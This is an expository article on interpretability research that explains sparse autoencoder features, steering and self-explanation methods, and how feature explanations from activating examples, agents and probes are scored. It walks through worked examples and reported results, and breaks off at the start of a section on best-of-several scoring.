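# Using a model's own output under intervention to explain its internal features

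## Features, directions and interventions

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these models, have found directions in the numbers that appear to represent specific things, such as a famous bridge, a bug in computer code or a tone of flattery. They call such a direction a feature. The methods that find features produce unlabelled vectors, so someone has to work out what each one means.

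One way to explain a feature is to insert its vector into the running model, or amplify the vector there, and let the model generate text. That text serves as the explanation of the feature, or as evidence for one. A self-explanation is an explanation that the model, or a lightly trained copy of it, generates under such an intervention. Whether the explanation is true or merely plausible depends a good deal on how the vector is inserted and on what one wants to know about the feature.

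### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

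Layers add to these vectors and do not overwrite them. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing of its own. The vector may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds by hand therefore reaches the later layers by the same route as the model's own activations.

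Rotating the whole space of the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything alone. Researchers therefore look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats both as useful working assumptions rather than laws. Some concepts have a more complicated geometry than a line. And, in the survey's example, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

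### Sparse autoencoders and decoder directions

The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. It has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder takes the activation h and produces z, a much longer list with one number per feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. Written out, its output is

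ĥ = b_dec + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

where vᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. That column is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active, and zᵢ tells how strongly the feature is active.

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖vᵢ‖. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given token. It includes ‖vᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing its output by shrinking the z values and lengthening the directions.

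In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries miss the rest, up to about a third of the variance, so explanations of their features cannot cover it.

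Most work on self-explanation treats the decoder column, rather than the encoder row, as the feature. The encoder has to distinguish a feature from others that overlap with it, so its weights partly reflect the features it has to exclude. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives roughly this reason for not expecting encoder weights to be clean representations, whereas the decoder weights are the pieces from which the SAE rebuilds the activation.

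### Replacing an activation and adding to it

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, and at some token it holds h = (2, 0, 1). The feature's decoder direction is v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The injection strength α sets the length of the inserted vector αv. If α = 5, then αv = (0, 3, 4).

Replacement discards the old activation:

h becomes αv = (0, 3, 4)

Addition keeps it:

h becomes h + αv = (2, 3, 5)

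The dot product with v measures how far an activation points along the feature. It was 0.8 before the intervention, and it is 5 after replacement and 5.8 after addition. The difference in the first coordinate matters more. Replacement erases the 2, along with whatever the model had stored there about the token and its context, while addition leaves it unchanged. Replacement therefore suits a placeholder word whose own meaning isn't needed, and addition suits running text that the model should go on processing. Addition along a feature's direction while the model runs is called steering. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) writes it as the activation plus a coefficient times the decoder vector.

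In many papers, clamping a feature means fixing its activation z at a chosen value c and running the SAE's decoder again. If the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct is left unchanged, this is the same as adding (c − z)v to h. In the toy case, if the encoder outputs z = 0.8, clamping to 5 adds 4.2v and gives (2, 2.52, 4.36), whose dot product with v is 5. Researchers clamp a feature to zero to subtract its current contribution and test what the model does without it.

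### What activates a feature and what it causes

Explaining what a feature means can mean describing either the inputs that activate it or its effect on the model's output once it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, trace this difference to the two halves of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The encoder weights determine whether the feature fires, based on the residual stream, and the decoder weights determine what the feature writes back to that stream.

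The two descriptions often agree. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. When they clamped the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an invented error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug. "Errors in code" is a fair description of both what activates the feature and what clamping it changes.

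*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature from layer 8 of one of Google's Gemma 2 models that is active on the word "primary" in its various spellings. Steering with this feature at low strength had no effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At medium strength the continuation mentioned a teacher, and at high strength it became "school school school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Someone who saw only the activating text would label the feature "the word primary", while someone who saw only the steered text would label it "schools" or "education" and be wrong about what activates it.

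How common is this? Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They took the twenty tokens that each decoder direction favours most when one multiplies it directly by the unembedding matrix. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in that list, and its output score reflects how probable the best-placed token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature. In the first half of the network input scores were high and output scores close to zero; in the last third it was the other way round, and the two were rarely high together. (A low input score does not mean that a feature has no recognisable trigger, only that its triggers are not the words it promotes.)

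Liu and Deng, working from the weights alone, saw a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of features whose decoder direction favours a coherent cluster of tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last, while the corresponding share for encoder directions fell. In the Gemma 2 models, which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the two shares followed nearly the same U-shaped curve. The split between early "detecting" features and late "producing" ones is therefore a tendency that varies with the model and the measure.

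The two answers can also complement each other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and pushes the output towards war. Together, these two observations point to expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest on its own.

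Self-explanation methods generally insert only a feature's decoder direction into the model, leaving out the encoder weights that determine when the feature fires. This may lose little when the encoder and decoder directions are nearly the same, as they tend to be in the Gemma 2 SAEs. When the directions differ more, a self-explanation could describe the feature's effect quite well but still be a poor guide to what triggers it.

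### Ways of using the model's own output

The most direct method is to ask the model what a feature means. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave a model the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and replaced the residual stream at X, in an early layer, with the feature's scaled decoder direction. The model then completed a sentence beginning "The meaning of the word 'X' is", defining the vector as it would a word. This assumes that a direction found in the middle of the network is still meaningful in an early layer, which is plausible because the layers share a residual stream, but not guaranteed.

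In steering, a researcher gives the model an open prompt such as "I think", which doesn't ask about the feature, adds the feature's direction at every position, and reads the output. When researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The output doesn't explain the feature by itself, so a person or a second model has to describe what the steered texts have in common. A variant from Gur-Arieh and colleagues needs less compute because it doesn't generate long texts. It lists the tokens whose scores change most when they amplify the feature.

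A third option is to train the model to explain features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add a decoder direction to the activations of a short fixed prompt and fine-tune the layers above that point until the model generates the matching explanation. The resulting model, which they call a verbalizer, can describe features that were not in its training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that a small amount of fine-tuning clearly beat prompting without training. However, fine-tuning alters the model under study. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid this by leaving the model frozen and training only an adapter, a small map that changes the vector before it is inserted. The untrained method inserts αh, where h now stands for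 the vector to be explained. Their simplest effective adapter inserts αh + b, where b is one learned vector shared by all features.

External methods explain a feature without asking the model to describe it. In one approach, an analyst, usually another language model, summarises the feature's activating examples, which are the texts on which it is most active. In another, a researcher chooses a concept and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the activations. Because these methods use real inputs, they are good at identifying what triggers a feature. But Meng and colleagues object that they describe what the examples share rather than what the feature represents. A probe can also find only what somebody thought to look for. The argument for asking the model instead is that it already uses these vectors, so it may be well placed to interpret them. Barez and colleagues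 discuss this idea as the privileged access hypothesis and find the evidence for it mixed.

### Why millions of explanations

Nobody can label 34 million features by hand, and the ones that matter most may be among those nobody would think to check. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bioweapons and backdoors in code. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the mere existence of such features, since a model that can represent lying does not necessarily lie. Still, auditors must know what a feature represents before they can monitor it or ask why it was active during a worrying answer, so a dictionary of this size is of little use to them without labels.

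Explaining features at scale can be expensive. Researchers must run the model over a large body of text to find activating examples, use a second model to summarise them for each feature, and repeat the process for every new SAE. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which itself studies external explanation, describes self-explanation as potentially cheaper because the model under study also generates the explanations.

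External explanation also has no data for some features. In the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, about 65 per cent of the features, some 22 million, were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A researcher can still insert their decoder directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activated some supposedly dead features in Gemma 2. Those inputs matter because a model will generate some text for almost any inserted vector, including a meaningless one.

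## Explaining a feature from outside

External explanation usually relies on activating examples, which a language model called the explainer summarises. The explainer receives only text, with marks showing where the feature was active, and not the feature's vector.

### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues set out a widely used version of this method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model under study in chunks of 256 tokens, recording which SAE features were active at each token and how strongly. For each feature, they drew 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and listed the activation strengths after each snippet. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for a short description of the pattern. One feature was active in snippets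 containing "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. If a feature responds to something several paragraphs back, a snippet this short won't include it.

The idea dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They explained neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, rather than SAE features. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and used the twenty that activated a neuron most, according to course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (*Automated Interpretability*, 2024). GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, just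 over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. An audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

Part of the trouble was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. SAE features are meant to separate those things, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored well above labels for neurons. They also labeled millions of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

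Many of these labels are on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows features alongside their activating examples. Its *oai_token-act-pair* labels come from OpenAI's original prompts, adapted for newer models. Other explainers on the site also receive the tokens a feature promotes in the output. In one example on Neuronpedia, the explainer used fragments of Welsh and Gaelic words, promoted tokens such as "Cym" and "Wel", and texts about Celtic languages and place names to produce a label about Welsh and Gaelic.

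### Which examples to show

Showing an explainer model only the examples that activate a feature most strongly tends to produce a narrow label. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. Another model then used each label to pick out activating texts, and was right 74 per cent of the time with the narrow label and 93 per cent with the wider one.

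Wider sampling can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the explainer wrote a label about food, often leftovers, when shown the strongest examples, and the model using that label was right 89 per cent of the time. When shown the broader sample, the explainer wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent, little better than guessing. Across more than 500 features, wider sampling still worked better on average, and showing the explainer more examples helped only slightly. The range of examples seems to matter more than the number, at least once there are a few dozen.

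A common compromise is to mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of activation strength. It draws them from only about 500,000 tokens, so a feature active once in 100,000 tokens would supply about five examples in all.

An explainer will usually produce some label even when the examples have little in common. Neuronpedia shows one explainer's reasoning about a feature whose top tokens were "itt", "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak". The explainer ruled out a shared topic, then suggested that the feature picks out the start of names or phrases and predicts how they continue, a description that would fit many features.

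### Common errors

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels of 50 features from a Gemma 2 SAE by hand. The labels came from Delphi, a software library released by Paulo and colleagues. Nineteen labels (38 per cent) failed, but only two were false, including one that gave "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u". Seven covered too much or too little, and seven described inputs although the feature was better explained by its effect on the output. The other three were too long or unclear to be useful.

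The most familiar problem is that labels are too broad. Bills and colleagues noticed this earlier, and Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) still describe it as a general tendency in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The error in the broad label is hard to detect with random texts, because few of them contain "stop".

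*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases where such a label failed completely. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it. The feature responded to material about Dart, a programming language. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. That label was wrong even though it fitted the examples, since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

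Activating examples also leave out the texts on which a feature should have been active but wasn't. A feature may be active on forty sentences about tax law and inactive on hundreds of similar ones, and it will still be labeled "tax law". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) finds that many features that look easy to interpret are unreliable in this way.

A label can also be true of a feature without identifying it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features from two small models that human experts had labelled. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101. If there are N features and nₐ of them carry label a, then knowing a feature's label provides, on average,

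log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits of information about which feature it is. Here that comes to 6.65 bits, while singling out one feature among 722 takes 9.5. Someone who knows the label is left with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

It is unclear how far this result applies to machine-written labels, which McCann expects to be worse but did not measure. Many of the most common labels in the set concern singular and plural, so the features were unusually similar. Features that represent the same concept in different layers may also deserve the same label. The human labels averaged three words, whereas explainers often write a full sentence, which gives them more room to distinguish features.

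Sometimes a label fails because of a flaw in the feature itself. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface for diagnosing failed labels and had three experts use it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each expert judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their verdicts to the rest. This gave an estimate that between 45 and 51 per cent of the features were well explained, but the classifier performed poorly. The hand judgements are more informative, although the experts did not look at a random sample. In the three sessions, they attributed 42, 36 and 39 failures to the SAE, and only 5, 9 and 6 to the explainer missing a pattern. Some of the features behind the SAE failures had no coherent pattern. Others divided a concept arbitrarily, such as one active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. If a feature has no coherent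 meaning, asking the model under study to explain it is unlikely to help either.

### Testing a label before accepting it

One response to these errors is to let the explainer run experiments. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent, a language model that works in a loop and acts on the results. The agent starts with the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model under study and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Once it has accepted or rejected every explanation, or run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a final description. The description can therefore include two explanations for a feature that responds to two unrelated things.

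One feature in a Qwen model had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". A Gemma feature labelled as thread synchronisation was active on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, using GPT-5 and the same activating examples for both. In a form of generation scoring, they had a model write new sentences from each explanation and counted how many activated the feature to at least half its highest recorded level.

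| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B: one-shot / SAGE | Qwen3-4B: one-shot / SAGE | Gemma-2-2B: one-shot / SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.12 / 0.67 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.56 |

The agent did better in every case, but each result is based on only ten features. The test also closely resembles the agent's search process, in which it writes sentences and checks whether they activate the feature. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing text. The one-shot labels scored 0.52 to 0.70 and the agent's labels scored 0.65 to 0.83, with no difference in one layer.

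Results from other agents are less encouraging. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one that could also steer the model, and on 27 features it averaged 81.6 per cent against Delphi's 83.8. Their tests all measured how well a label identifies existing activating text, which is where SAGE gained least. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that a refined label beat the one-shot label for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the explainer. But up to four refined labels competed against a single original, so a refined label would come first in a random ranking up to 80 per cent of the time. Individual cases are more persuasive, such as one where their agent corrected a label about technology and troubleshooting for a feature that mainly responded to informal French.

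These results suggest that experiments are good at finding text that triggers a feature and at correcting particular mistakes. The evidence that they improve labels in general is weaker.

### What labelling costs

One pass of the corpus through the model collects examples for every feature in a dictionary, but it has to be long enough to catch rare features. In the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, about 30 per cent of the features in a large Gemma 2 SAE were active fewer than 200 times, and 15 per cent were never active. The never-active share fell to 5 per cent with chunks of 1,024 tokens, and to 1 per cent with text closer to the SAE's training data. Some features that appear "dead" are therefore only missing from the sample. Collecting 40 examples of a feature that is active once in ten million tokens would require a corpus of 400 million tokens.

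Labelling takes one cheap explainer call per feature. Paulo and colleagues put the price at $200 per million features. At that rate, explainer calls for all 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $7,000. The price depends on the explainer. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated $160 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the labels costs more than writing them, as testing each one on 100 texts with Llama 70B came to roughly $6,000 to $7,000 per million features.

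Explaining features with an agent costs much more than one-shot labeling. SAGE used about 26,500 tokens per turn when it started with ten explanations, against roughly 1,000 for a whole one-shot label. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million at that rate. That may be reasonable for a few features that matter to an audit, but hardly for a whole dictionary. Self-explanation could therefore save a lot compared with an agent, but little compared with a one-shot label.

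### Probes

A probe starts with a concept rather than a feature. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a text is in French. They collect texts in French and in other languages, label them y = 1 and y = 0, run them through the model and record the activation h at a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p is close to the correct label. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that it has not seen.

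If the probe does well, the activations at that layer contain enough information to tell French from other languages, at least for texts like those in the test. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that a single feature represents it. To connect the concept to features, researchers can train the probe on a few SAE feature activations instead of on h. They can also look for features without training a probe. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a contrastive method that averages each feature's activation separately over texts with and without the property, then picks the features whose averages differ most.

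Features chosen this way may track something that merely accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that supposed reasoning features may respond to cue words common in reasoning. They test this by inserting such tokens into other text and checking whether the features activate. A successful probe also may not validate the features it uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes on a few features scored 0.72 with a fully trained SAE and 0.69 with a baseline whose components were partly random. Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 and 0.87, so the same doubt applies to labels from activating examples.

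Researchers must choose a probe's concept in advance because training requires a value of y for every text. Meng and colleagues note that the result also depends on how people define the concept. The activating-example pipeline doesn't require such labels, because the feature's own activations select the texts and the explainer can describe them in any terms. The drawback is that researchers have no labelled texts to check the description against, as they do with a probe's answers.

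## How an explanation is scored

When researchers have no labelled texts to check an explanation against, they usually judge it by what it helps someone predict. Most scores test whether it predicts where the feature is active. A few test whether it predicts what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature. The choice of score can therefore determine whether self-explanation or external explanation appears better.

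### Predicting where a feature is active

Simulation scoring is the test that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. A language model predicts from the explanation how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a, taken over all tokens t:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and guessing scores about 0. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the score, so the simulator only has to match the pattern of the activations.

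Because features are rarely active, researchers usually mix strongly activating texts with random ones, which makes the score lenient towards broad labels. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark every "stop" and still correlate well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured this leniency in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took units with a well-fitting concept, counted random inputs as extra examples of that concept until the number of examples doubled, and checked whether the score fell. The correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units when the test inputs were sampled at random, but for only 60 per cent with the usual mixture.

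Detection scoring asks an easier question. A scorer model reads the label and a set of whole snippets, and says which of them activate the feature, without having to find the token. Researchers summarise the answers in one of two ways. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of other texts that it rejects. F1 combines recall, the share of activating texts it accepts, with precision, the share of accepted texts that really are activating:

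F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens in each snippet and asks the scorer whether they fit the label. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al.) describes a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted, but 0.43 on detection, because the label didn't indicate which sentences containing such verbs activate the feature.

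Generation scoring tests a label by having a model write new texts from it and checking whether they activate the feature. Han and colleagues used this method on their agent. Pepper and colleagues have the model write very short conversations and count one as a hit if the feature is active on any token, however weakly. The hit rate is the share of a label's texts that are hits, and coverage is the share of features with at least one hit.

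This score favours narrow labels. A generator given the label "stop after don't" will write texts that activate the feature, and the test won't show that "won't stop" activates it too. A low hit rate may also come from the feature rather than the label, since *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* finds features that stay inactive on texts that people can't tell apart from real activating examples. Average sensitivity falls as SAE dictionaries get larger, so hit rates are hard to compare across sizes.

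### One feature, three labels

Suppose a feature activates on any mention of citrus fruit. The detection test uses 100 activating snippets, 40 of which mention lemons, and 100 random snippets, five of which mention a food other than citrus. Suppose also that the scorer applies each label perfectly and that one in ten texts about food mentions a citrus fruit.

| Label | Activating texts accepted | Other texts accepted | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Generation hits |
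|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "food" (too broad) | 100 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.975 | 0.98 | 1 of 10 |
| "lemons" (too narrow) | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 10 of 10 |
| "citrus fruit" (correct) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |

"Food" scores far higher than "lemons" on detection but far lower on the hit rate. The hit rate doesn't separate "lemons" from the correct label, and coverage doesn't separate any of the three labels, since it requires only one hit.

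The near-perfect detection score for "food" depends on half the test texts being about citrus fruit. If only one snippet in 1,000 mentioned it, as might happen in ordinary text, the label would match about 50 wrong snippets for every right one. Its F1 would drop from 0.98 to 0.04, while that of "lemons" would stay at 0.57. Balanced accuracy would not change. Oikarinen and colleagues also find that F1 penalises labels that are too broad while balanced accuracy often doesn't, but F1 loses most of that advantage when it is computed on an artificially even mixture of texts. Harder test texts would also help, and EleutherAI tried using ones that activate features with similar decoder directions.

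The same reversal occurs in real features. For one feature in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pepper and colleagues' adapter produced the label "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", which had an F1 of 0.86 and no generation hits. The same adapter also produced "Windows operating system release history and timeline", which had an F1 of 0 and a hit on every text. Pepper and colleagues picked this case from 1,000 features because the disagreement was so large, but its direction matches the arithmetic.

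### Shortcuts and unstable scores

A good score doesn't prove that the scorer used the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most activating snippets were cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the language models rarely gave the same answer, so they probably did read the explanations.

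A simple control is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. On texts that Chen cropped at random, one simulator scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and that gap is better evidence than the 0.331 alone.

Scores for individual features can also vary a great deal with details of the scoring procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from two models after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. For detection, the share was 0.75 and 0.85 in the two models when they changed the explainer model, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew a different random set of activating examples. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the explanation, at 0.24 and 0.27, although it had agreed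 best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. Average scores were much steadier than the rankings of individual features. A detection score may therefore help to compare two methods over hundreds of features, but it is weak evidence for preferring one label over another for a single feature.

### Scoring an effect

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation scoring all test an explanation against what activates a feature, so an accurate description of what the feature does can fail them. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on various function words and punctuation marks but promoted "she", "her" and "herself" as the next word. "Promotes female pronouns" is a good explanation of this feature, but a scorer would have to work out where Pythia was about to write such a pronoun to do well on detection with it.

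Generation scoring might give a higher score in this case, since a text that contains "she" also contains the place just before it, where the feature could be active. It would probably not help with the feature that is active on business competition and pushes the output towards war, because a generator given the label "war" would write about battles. This problem is especially likely to affect self-explanations because they usually come from the decoder direction alone. A low score could mean that the model made the explanation up, or that the explanation correctly describes an effect that nobody tested.

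Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such cases. The model under study continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the intervention. A scorer model then reads each continuation and computes how probable it finds the explanation:

S = average of [log p(explanation | steered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

If the explanation is twenty times as probable after the steered text as after the unsteered text, that pair contributes log 20, or about 3, to the score. A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to explain, because the model starts repeating a few words. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence).

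One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection, not far above guessing. Across the features tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so a researcher who discarded every feature with a poor fuzzing score would lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

### Testing both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each explanation two pass-or-fail tests. For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that, according to the explanation, should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the explanation passes if the average is higher for the first five.

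For the output score, the model under study continues three open prompts with the feature amplified to four different levels, which gives twelve short texts. Two other features, chosen at random, each provide another twelve texts in the same way. A judge model then receives the explanation and the three sets of texts. The explanation passes if the judge picks the right set, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

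On SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating examples did better on the input test, but labels based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the output test, passing 56.5 per cent of the time against 49.2 per cent. *SAEExplainer* has since adopted both tests.

Both tests are coarse. In the citrus example, "lemons" would always pass the input test, and "food" would pass whenever at least one of five food sentences mentioned a citrus fruit, which happens 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent of the time. A tiny difference in activation counts as much as a large one. The output test compares the feature with random others, so "food" would probably be enough to tell texts about oranges from texts about tax law and football. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call the output test fairly noisy, and suspect that long explanations help on the input test and concise ones on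 the output test. Using both tests still stops a method from winning merely because a test uses the same kind of evidence as the method.

### Agreement with an existing label

Researchers can also compare a new explanation with an existing label. They can use a judge model to check whether the two match, apply a text-similarity measure, or compute the probability that the explaining model assigns to the existing label. This takes little compute and suits methods that train on existing labels, but it measures whether a method reproduces those labels, including their mistakes.

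In an example from Pepper and colleagues, a feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others. Only 2 per cent of the texts written from that label activated the feature. Their trained adapter produced "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written from that explanation activated the feature. Scoring explanations by their agreement with the original label would have penalised the better one. Parkhamchuk and Payne's hand check suggests that faulty labels are common enough for this to matter.

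Similar wording is weak evidence of an explanation's quality. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations of the same feature stayed very similar, by standard measures, even when their scores changed substantially.

Agreement between an explanation and a reference is stronger evidence when researchers know what the vector should represent. Pepper and colleagues made vectors by recording the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about factorials" and subtracting the average over all topics. They then checked whether each vector's explanation was closest to the correct topic out of nearly 50,000. The correct topic comes from the prompt, so the test doesn't rely on another model's guess about what a feature represents. SAE features have no known correct explanation to compare against.

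### The best of several attempts

Self-explanation methods often produce several candidate explanations for each feature, for example by varying the injection strength, and keep the one that scores best. This raises the score in two ways.

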